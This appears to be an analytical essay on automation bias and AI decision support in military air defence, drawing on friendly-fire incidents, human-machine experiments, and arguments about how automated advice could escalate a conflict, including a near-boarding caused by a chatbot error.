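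Central Command opened an investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire, but that listing doesn't explain the mistake. The important unknowns are whether the F-15Es were sending IFF codes, what the Kuwaiti radar operators saw, and whether anyone on the ground told the pilot to shoot.

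None of these accounts ties AI to the shootdown. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* makes that connection in its title and asks whether a crew or its software failed to recognise the IFF signal. The question is reasonable, but if the Kuwaiti pilot acted as the Journal's sources say, the shootdown looks more like a familiar human failure to identify an aircraft before firing.

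A more telling detail is that about 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had got through to Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. Both Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Journal's source describe the Kuwaiti forces as on edge afterwards. The next aircraft that looked suspicious to them were American.

Another case followed on 4 December, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command calls "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. According to Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026), Iran had been launching drones and missiles at ships and US forces nearby, and the military did not make clear whether anything had hit the jet. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that a preliminary investigation confirmed it as friendly fire, a term the Pentagon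 has since replaced with "incorrect targeting". It is too early to say what went wrong.

### Port Shuaiba and the empty screen

At Port Shuaiba, the defences missed a real threat. Radar never picked up the drone, and the soldiers had left their bunkers when the all-clear came after the third alarm since 10 p.m. Their only warning was an odd sound, which ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports they heard for about ten seconds before the explosion.

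A blank radar screen is good evidence of a clear sky only if the radar would probably have detected an attacker. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a drone is on its way. If the radar detects 95 percent of such drones, a blank screen cuts the chance to about 0.6 percent, and leaving the bunker is a reasonable risk. If it detects only 20 percent, the chance is still about 8 percent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so whoever gave the all-clear may have had no reason to doubt it.

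The organisation had reasons to expect the worse of these cases. Planners had moved the unit to the port because they thought Iran was unlikely to attack it. The Straits Times reports that the port's only US air defence was a Patriot system near another base, which was ill-equipped to shoot down drones. One soldier told investigators that the regional command had said counter-drone equipment for the site "was not a priority". IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* repeats a Stars and Stripes report that the unit asked for more protection in the week before the attack and never got it. Major General John Hinson, who oversaw the unit, told investigators that it had rehearsed for drone attacks and had adequate bunkers. Even if the bunkers were adequate, the soldiers needed an alarm to know when to use them.

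Something similar had happened in January 2024 at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, where a drone killed three soldiers. At first, officials thought the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. But the Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reports that, according to the military's initial assessment, the drone probably flew too low for the base to detect. Better software might have corrected a mistaken identity, but it could not have identified a drone that no sensor had picked up, as at Port Shuaiba.

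### Vincennes and the Patriots

In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes had the correct information available but acted against it, whereas at Port Shuaiba the screen was empty. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. About seven minutes later, Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

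Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's statements with the data that Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. But crew members had reported that it was descending and speeding up, and one had announced a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left the IFF query set on the area around the airport and picked up a military aircraft's reply from there.

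The crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. Fogarty thought that stress and expectation had led them to distort what they saw. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway suggested another explanation. A nearby frigate was also tracking the airliner, and when the network merged the two ships' records, it gave the airliner a new track number. The old number then went to a distant American jet, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude of the old track would have received the jet's altitude instead of the airliner's. The two explanations are compatible, since a crew expecting an attack had little reason to question an altitude that fitted that expectation.

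Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but he also recommended changing its displays. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it off a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. This is hard to do during a gun battle, which suggests that the design itself was flawed.

In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot crews erred in the other direction and trusted the software when it was wrong. On the night of 22 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. Shukla reports that the US inquiry found the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The Royal Air Force's inquiry also blamed the criteria for classifying such missiles, the rules of engagement,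 and missing communications equipment, which had cut the battery off from the wider air picture. Nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, and if the Patriot crew had paused, the software might well have corrected the classification.

Eleven days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the losses in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the Army had trained operators to trust a largely automatic system, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks while friendly coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

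When friendly sorties far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier can produce a large share of false warnings. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. An operator who had practised only on simulated missile raids would not have known that so many warnings were false. A Patriot platoon leader whom Shukla quotes complained that training battles had so much going on that "all it trains you to do is just react".

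The board also noted that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Two decades later, IFF on Gettysburg had likewise performed poorly without being properly fixed.

The Vincennes and Patriot crews needed a second, independent source of information and enough time to consult it. Their cases are a poor basis for a general rule about trusting machines, because an order to trust the system more might have saved the airliner but would have made the Patriot losses more likely.

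### When silence looks hostile

In all these cases except Port Shuaiba, and perhaps Kuwait, crews treated a missing reply as a sign of danger. The Tornado did not return the right code. The crew of the Vincennes repeatedly radioed warnings to the airliner, mostly on a military frequency it couldn't receive, and took its silence as further evidence of hostile intent. On Gettysburg, the equipment that should have received the reply was failing, and the people on watch didn't know.

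An operator who doesn't know that the IFF equipment is faulty can badly misjudge a track that doesn't reply. Suppose ten friendly aircraft approach a ship for every missile, missiles never answer an IFF query, and working equipment gets a reply from 99 percent of the friendly aircraft. A silent track is then about 91 percent likely to be a missile. If a fault makes the equipment miss half of the friendly replies, the likelihood drops to 17 percent. The operator sees the same silent track in both cases, so someone who doesn't know about the fault will be very confident that it is a missile when it is probably a friendly aircraft.

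This is probably where better software could help most. A program could count how often known friendly aircraft answer IFF signals and warn the crew when several stop answering at once, because that points to a fault in the ship rather than the sudden arrival of many enemies. It could also pass the warning to the next watch automatically. Much of this doesn't need AI. Gettysburg's log recorded eleven faults a day, which was what the new watch most needed to know, and a counter beside the IFF display would have shown them.

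AI can help more by adding context. Some people in the strike group knew that the tankers were still in the air and that one of them was talking to the carrier's controllers. A program that compared the cruiser's unknown tracks with the landing schedule and the controllers' radio traffic might have labelled both jets as probably friendly before anyone decided to fire. But it would have needed working links to get that information, and the links were among the systems that had been failing.

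The same kind of program could make the problem worse if it doesn't show the reasons for its conclusions. Suppose it combines speed, direction and the missing IFF reply into one label that reads "cruise missile, 94 percent". If the designers wrongly assumed that the IFF works, the crew can't see the error behind the label, which looks more authoritative than "unknown". On Gettysburg, the screens showed unknown contacts and people decided that they were missiles, but a crew shown the label "missile" would have even less reason to question it.

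### Errors that travel

A network can also spread one person's mistake. On Vincennes, an operator misread a code and announced an F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and others in the room then looked at their own screens with an F-14 in mind. Digital networks spread mistakes faster and over longer distances. If one ship wrongly labels a track hostile, every ship that receives the label may display it, and an officer who checks with another ship may hear the same mistake repeated.

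Suppose two ships judge a track independently, each is right 90 percent of the time, and the track is as likely to be friendly as hostile. When both call it hostile, they are right almost 99 percent of the time. But if one has copied the other's label, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance of a mistake is still 10 percent. An officer who takes the copy for a second opinion will think the risk is about eight times smaller than it is.

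Fusion software can reduce this danger by recording where each piece of evidence came from and counting it only once. Doing so is harder when a model blends dozens of feeds, or when several ships run the same model and so are prone to the same errors.

Shared pictures also help people catch mistakes. The strike group's lawyer could spot the friendly symbols only because the group had a common display. Cutting the network to stop errors from spreading would be a mistake, since the British inquiry into the Tornado blamed a lack of connections for the battery's narrow view. The lawyer saw the picture from outside the firing team and had not already decided what the track was. A navy that uses AI to reduce the number of people watching may lose some of those accidental checks without noticing.

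A crew or pilot with a wrong picture of the battle also tends to take several wrong shots in a row. Gettysburg fired at two jets and targeted a third, and three F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. Such mistakes aren't independent, because whatever made the crew or pilot misjudge one aircraft is still true when the next one appears. If they were independent and each had a 1 percent chance, three in a row would happen once in a million tries. If a ship has just fired at one aircraft in a formation and any doubt arises about that aircraft's identity, the software should put the whole group on hold instead of treating each track as a fresh case.

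### The fear of firing late

Crews know that waiting to fire can get them killed. The year before Vincennes shot down the airliner, the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

Suppose a captain counts only lives and must decide whether to fire at a track that might be a missile, which would kill 37 people if it got through. If the track could otherwise only be a friendly two-seat jet, whose crew would both die, firing saves lives on average when the chance of a missile is above about 5 percent. If it could otherwise only be an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance has to be above about 89 percent. A crew that has stopped considering airliners can therefore reason sensibly about the missile and the jet and still make a terrible decision.

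In the earlier example, a crew that knew about the IFF fault would have put the chance of a missile at 17 percent. That is still above the 5 percent figure, so firing would be justified if the only choices were to fire now or never. Knowing about the fault helps mainly because it gives the crew a reason to spend the remaining seconds on a radio call or another look at the track. Gettysburg's investigators thought there had been time for that.

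AI could make this choice easier by finding threats earlier and showing how long a captain can wait before launching an interceptor. A captain who can see that 50 seconds remain is less likely to fire in the first 20. But Shanahan's doubt applies here too, since commanders may not use the saved time for checking.

The fear also changes from day to day. Kuwaiti forces seem to have become quicker to shoot after Port Shuaiba. After the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Shukla, the strike group sharply cut its flying and tightened its air-defence procedures, which presumably made it slower to shoot. When each crew judges for itself how much suspicion justifies firing, the threshold varies from ship to ship, and a nervous crew endangers only the aircraft within its range. But if the threshold is a setting in shared software, a command that has just lost soldiers to an undetected drone can lower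 it for the whole force in one update. Every friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder will then be at greater risk until someone raises it again.

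## Do people catch the machine's mistakes when time is short?

The Patriot crews of 2003 showed automation bias, or too much reliance on a machine, when they followed wrong labels. The crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data, which is an example of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, such as by firing at a friendly jet that the software has labelled a missile. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something the machine also missed, as some staff using Maven seem to have done at Minab. Omissions are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people searching for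 rare cancers relied too heavily on a computer's cue. They missed 32 percent of the tumours when the cue was presented one way and 21 percent when it was presented another way.

Greater accuracy can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If each check takes ten seconds and the software is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer finds a mistake about every 100 seconds. If it is wrong one time in 1,000, the reviewer finds one about every two hours and 47 minutes, and checking starts to feel like a waste of time.

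A less watchful crew may still make fewer mistakes overall if its program is more accurate. Out of 1,000 recommendations, ten errors get through if the program is wrong one time in ten and the crew catches 90 percent of them, but only one gets through if the program is wrong one time in 1,000 and the crew catches nothing. The danger is that the crew loses the habit of checking during quiet months and the enemy then does something new. If the better program's error rate rises to 5 percent in battle and the crew still catches nothing, 50 errors get through.

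Too many false alarms, by contrast, make people slower to respond even to real ones. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) describe this as the "cry wolf" effect in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Respondents learned to compare features such as the shape of the wings and tail, then did five practice rounds with no time limit. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had either seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

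After most answers, respondents received advice that the organisers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The organisers described this adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice would be right. Respondents could then keep their answer or change it.

They changed it in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. The differences are modest, and the 16 percent figure is especially uncertain because few respondents scored near the top of the 0-to-1 scale, and three quarters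 scored below about 0.31.

Changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The average respondent got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The rate of switching therefore measures how much advice influences people, not how often it misleads them.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They focused on the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the guide. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 12 percent) and the survey group about 18 percent (15 to 21 percent), after adjusting for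 differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The paper's lower rates, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because only people who start with the right answer can abandon it after wrong advice. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. If each group did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, about 11 percent of the cadets who started with the right answer gave it up, compared with 35 percent of the public. The cadets may also have deferred less because they were better at recognising aircraft. Practice scores made no significant difference in the statistical analysis, which counts against that explanation, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

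The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the organisers called it extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they called it still in training. The public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. (The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text, but the cadets switch much less than the public in both.) Kahn and colleagues reasonably call the cadets better calibrated, but the cadets were responding to a description, and the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Officers in a war will also have to take somebody's word for how well a tool was tested and whether the tests resembled the battle.

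The result on algorithm aversion is much weaker, because the analysis seems to include even rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds would have included such advice, and the analysis covers 516. The reported aversion rates of 44 percent for the cadets and 45 percent for the public therefore don't reliably show that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The experiment is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but it can't establish whether they were also too reluctant to accept help.

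Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the cadets' advantage but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The survey also left out most of what makes a battle hard. It took a median of 12 minutes and involved ten decisions, whereas a watch officer may face hundreds in a row. Nobody was tired or under fire, and no commander set the pace or demanded to know why someone had held back. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because people could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

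### Less time, more work and no sleep

In the 9,000-person experiment, people switched to the algorithm's answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They had less time in those rounds, but the aircraft were also better hidden, so the increase may have had little to do with time.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the set. The AI was a real program that did badly on about half the images. Its advice still reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

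The advice helped less with the yes-or-no judgement of whether the share was above 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 cases, about 7 percent, experts abandoned a correct judgement for the software's wrong one. In 29 cases, they changed a wrong judgement to a correct one. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people don't always give the same answer two weeks apart. But a decision to fire is also a yes-or-no judgement, and advice that improves the average estimate may not improve that decision.

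These reversals were equally common with and without the ten-second limit, at 19 each, but the limit seems to have made them worse. The average error in such cases was 28 points with the limit and 19 without, though 19 cases are too few to be sure. Across all the images, the limit led to a small but real rise in the weight experts gave to the AI's estimate, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright.

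Other experiments found that people made worse use of automation under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject software's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People made more mistakes when they had 12 seconds. More information about the software's reasoning helped but didn't remove the effect of the deadline, perhaps because people need time to read explanations too. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90 percent under low time pressure to 84 percent under high, mostly because people missed more of the items they were looking for. Accuracy was also slightly lower with an automated aid (86 percent) than without one (88 percent).

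Rosbach and colleagues note that in some earlier studies, time pressure made people trust machines less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend (2025)*, which is about emergency medicine, suggests a reason. In the earlier experiments it describes, people short of time seemed to stick with whichever came first, the machine's advice or their own judgment. A Patriot screen shows the software's symbol first, so time pressure probably makes operators more likely to accept it. On the Vincennes, people had already decided the aircraft was an F-14, and haste may have helped keep them to that judgment.

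People also seem to rely more on automation when their workload is high. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 active-duty military aviators who handled several simulated flying tasks at once. They could hand tasks to automation that was right 70 or 90 percent of the time. The aviators followed more of its prompts when their workload felt higher. Their stated trust in the automation did not predict how much they used it. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link, but a commander shouldn't assume that officers who express scepticism in a questionnaire will remain sceptical in a busy operations room.

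Smith and colleagues had 36 military personnel search sonar images for threats on the seabed over about 24 hours without sleep, with software marking likely spots. When rested, they found about 79 percent of the targets with or without the software. At the end, they found 78 percent with it. But as they tired, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. That matters because commanders use operators' confidence to decide what to send to investigate. It would matter even more in an air-defence crew, where a tired officer who feels certain may see no reason to check. Nobody searched without the software while tired, so the experiment can't show whether the software kept the detection rate up.

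In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and people had to remember which it had carried before deciding, with no time limit, whether to launch a missile. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent.

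The cadets were far harder to mislead, perhaps partly because of their training. A more basic difference is that they could check the advice against the picture and the guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of something they saw for 0.65 seconds. More time wouldn't have helped them, because they could no longer see what they were judging.

Real danger might make people more careful than they are in a laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* offers some support for this. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real jobs than when online workers did tasks they had no stake in. However, *Raising the Stakes (2025)* reports that people took longer over decisions with higher stakes but, if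 anything, deferred more to wrong advice. The increase in deference was not statistically significant, so it gives only some reason to doubt that danger prevents automation bias.

None of these experiments combines a deadline, exhaustion, danger and a long run of decisions. The best guess is that a trained crew will catch most of the errors it has the time and information to check, and far fewer of the rest.

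### What checking is worth

Suppose that 200 friendly flights a day pass through a defended area and that the software has a 1 percent chance of labelling each one hostile, for an average of two errors a day. Over a 30-day month, a crew that catches 90 percent of these errors would fire at six friendly aircraft, while a crew that catches half would fire at 30.

Both crews fall within the range seen in the experiments. If the estimate above is right, the cadets kept a correct answer about 89 percent of the time when the software was wrong. Holbrook's participants, who had nothing to check against, resisted the robot's disagreement only 42 percent of the time. A good crew can also perform poorly if it runs out of time. If it catches 90 percent of the errors it examines but can examine only half the tracks before it must fire, it catches 45 percent of all errors.

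The average does not show how much worse some days can be. If an IFF fault leads the software to label 50 friendly flights hostile in one afternoon, a crew that still catches 90 percent of the errors will fire at five of them, as many as it would normally fire at in 25 days. The crew might also catch fewer than 90 percent, because the fault may have removed the evidence it would have used to correct the software.

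A crew that questions many labels will also sometimes hold fire on a real attacker. Suppose the crew that catches 90 percent of the errors holds fire on 10 percent of real attackers, while the more trusting crew holds fire on 1 percent.

| | Suspicious crew | Trusting crew |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft fired at per day | 0.2 | 1 |
| Attackers let past on a day with 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Attackers let past on a day with 200 | 20 | 2 |

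On the day with 20 attackers, the suspicious crew fires at 0.8 fewer friendly aircraft but lets 1.8 more attackers past. If each of those shots at friendly aircraft would have killed two people, the crew's caution saves 1.6 lives. If other defences stop 80 percent of the attackers it lets past, 0.36 more get through. The trusting crew then saves more lives overall if each attacker that gets through kills more than about four people on average. On the day with 200 attackers, that threshold falls to about 0.4 people.

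A crew's level of suspicion should therefore change with conditions during a war. The crew should lean towards trusting the software in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, and towards doubting it on a quiet day when many friendly jets are returning.

The calculation also overstates the conflict between the two aims, because it holds each crew's skill fixed. A second source of information, such as the Vincennes and Patriot crews needed, could help a crew both catch more errors and hold fire less often against real attackers. Ordering a crew to be more careful without giving it new information mostly exchanges one kind of mistake for the other.

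### Is the human in the loop a formality?

Many critics of military AI think that people who approve a machine's recommendations will eventually stop making real decisions. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the result "habituated compliance", in which a commander accepts one recommendation after another without scrutiny. They cite research suggesting that people accept plainly wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time. That is well above the cadets' 8 percent and slightly above the 58 percent in Holbrook's experiment, so it looks more like a worst case than a typical figure.

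Their more interesting argument is that commanders develop judgement by using it, often badly at first, so an officer who spends ten years approving a program's plans may never learn to recognise a bad one. None of the experiments described here can test this, since even the one with sleep-deprived sonar operators lasted only about a day. The argument is still plausible, and if it is right, the performance of today's cadets would be a misleading guide to how colonels will perform in 2045.

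Kahn (2025), one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, partly agrees with the critics. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, she writes that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". She argues that testing, training and doctrine are what matter, and that armed forces can control these more tightly than most companies can. She points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer does the job better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible. Relying on the machine is sensible here, but a catapult launch is nearly the same every time, and no enemy is trying to disguise it.

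Kahn and colleagues add that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not with the operator's psychology. The training of the Patriot crews supports this argument, as does Kahn and colleagues' own interpretation of the Gaza case.

This reply is right about where much of the responsibility lies, but it isn't very reassuring, because the people who decide on training and rules of engagement also decide how many targets they want and how soon. At Minab they set the deadline and had already cut the staff who might have questioned the list. Command climate can also make approval the safer choice for an officer. One who rejects a correct recommendation may have to explain why a launcher escaped, while one who approves a wrong recommendation can say that the system, the analysts and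 the procedure all supported the decision.

Training also can't make up for every fault in the software. The large displays on the Vincennes didn't show altitude, so the crew couldn't use them to check an aircraft's label against its altitude. The person in the loop is most likely to become a formality when the software supplies all the information and the commander allows no time to look for more. The cadets' good habits wouldn't help much in that situation.

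A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are catching the machine's mistakes. If a program is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99 of every 100 recommendations, and so does a careless reviewer who rejects one at random. The difference is whether the rejected recommendation was the mistaken one, and an armed force can learn that only by establishing afterwards what each target really was.

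## How could faster advice turn a battle into a wider war?

A crew that fires at a friendly jet will, at worst, destroy it and kill its aviators. But if the aircraft belongs to another nuclear power, that country's leaders decide how to respond, perhaps within minutes and with equally poor information. In a 2023 report for the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes limits on weapons, Klare made the best-known argument that AI advice makes such moments more dangerous.

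The argument has four premises. Faster and more destructive conventional weapons leave commanders less time to decide. To keep up, commanders turn to automated advice. The systems that give this advice can fail, and enemies can deceive them. These systems will also connect to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. An error in a conventional battle could then raise a nuclear alarm.

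### How well the premises hold up

Leaders have less time to respond when missiles are launched from closer range. The US warning system was designed to give them up to 30 minutes after the launch of an intercontinental missile, and Klare contrasts this with new conventional missiles that could arrive in five. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 500 kilometres in five minutes, so Klare's five-minute figure fits a regional war in which the launchers are already close.

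Over longer distances, the main change is later detection. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets, fly little faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles but get much closer before the defender detects them. Much of this is due to the curve of the Earth. A ground radar can see an object 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but an object 50 kilometres up from only about 800. At 6 kilometres a second, the higher object gives roughly ten minutes' notice and the lower one two. Satellites should still detect the heat of either launch, so leaders would get the first warning just as early but would have far less time left once radar confirmed it.

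Commanders already rely on automated advice in conventional war, as the campaign against Iran showed. Governments have been warier of using AI with nuclear weapons. When two American writers proposed in 2019 that AI with preset responses should direct US nuclear forces, Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, flatly rejected the idea. Klare is more concerned about software that sorts the data and narrows the options before a leader sees them. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review listed decision-support technology among the aims of its overhaul of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

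The Minab strike and the DASH experiments leave little doubt that advice can fail. Klare adds that developers of nuclear warning systems have no real nuclear first strikes to train a model on and must use simulations. He also argues that a machine can't tell whether a sudden troop movement is a routine rotation or the start of an attack, and may treat it as an attack. This second point is weaker, because a program tuned to avoid false alarms would treat the movement as routine, and might then miss a real attack.

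The evidence for a link between conventional and nuclear command systems comes mostly from two officers. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would "operate in significant elements of JADC2", the Pentagon's plan for linking every service's sensors and weapons. Admiral Chas Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2022 that NC3 and JADC2 had to overlap to a great extent. Klare infers that data from a conventional battle might flow automatically into nuclear warning systems and raise the level of alert.

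That is possible, but an overlap between networks isn't enough for an error to spread from one to the other. For a false track to cause nuclear alarm, engineers would have to feed conventional tracks into the warning system, and officers there would have to believe the track even if their own sensors showed nothing. Hyten also said that some nuclear elements would stay separate, but the public record doesn't show which. This premise, in the form Klare states it, is the least certain of the four.

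The argument doesn't depend entirely on it, however. The same radars and command posts can serve conventional and nuclear forces whatever software runs on them, and the same leaders receive reports on both. A president who has just read a false report of a Chinese attack at sea will take an ambiguous missile warning more seriously, even if the two reports came through separate computers.

### An error that looks like an attack

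In the closest real case, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because of a false report that it was carrying nuclear components. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report had circulated in the military that spring, during the war with Iran.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

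The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Commanders might have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but they are used to trusting a report in the usual format. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that officials described no single standard for checking what AI produces.

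One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive more plausibly writes that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but would have led to a broader conflict only in the wrong circumstances. Several more people in Washington and Beijing would have had to make bad decisions before anyone fired a missile. CNN's account relies on anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

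Officials caught this error because they had time to check it. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so waiting a few hours to verify a report does little harm. A crew that thinks it sees a missile can't wait that long.

Suppose a US cruiser is watching a Chinese naval exercise when its software labels a Chinese patrol aircraft as an anti-ship missile, and the crew shoots it down. Crews have shot down their own side's aircraft before, and the USS Gettysburg's strike group took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire even though the victims were American. Washington may need some time to learn that shooting down the Chinese aircraft was a mistake. Meanwhile, Chinese software has already given commanders several ways to retaliate.

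Beijing then has to decide whether to believe an American apology. Suppose that in calm times there are 20 accidental shootdowns like this one for every deliberate one. The chance that this one was deliberate would be about 5 percent. In a crisis, with perhaps one accident for every deliberate attack, the chance would be 50 percent, even though the wreckage would look the same as in calm times. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay for a Texas National Security Review roundtable, Horowitz (2026) notes that it is especially hard to show that something was an accident when software was involved. The cruiser's records might prove that the shootdown was accidental, but the navy would be reluctant to hand them over.

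### Opposing systems and the flash war

A flash war is a hypothetical rapid escalation in which opposing automated systems react to each other before people can intervene. Klare takes the idea from Paul Scharre, a researcher on military technology. In Scharre's scenario, each country's software wrongly identifies the other's moves as signs of an imminent attack. Other computers then order preparations to retaliate, which the enemy's software classifies as further evidence of an attack.

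Something similar could happen with systems that only give advice. Two hostile fleets are exercising 300 kilometres apart when drones from the first drift closer than usual. The second side's software recommends switching on the radars that guide its missiles. Navies switch on these radars before firing, so the first side's software recommends moving its missile launchers on shore out of their garrisons. Launchers also move before they fire, so the second side's software recommends sending up bombers. Officers approve each step within a minute or two because it looks defensive and sensible. After a quarter of an hour both sides are ready to attack, and each could cite its own log as evidence that the other started it.

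The usual analogy is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about a tenth of its value within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Each program could work as intended and still contribute to a result that none of the designers wanted, and testing each one alone would not have revealed this. Armed forces are in a worse position than banks because they can't test their systems against the enemy's software. AI Frontiers therefore expects the first direct encounter between opposing military AI systems to happen in a live crisis.

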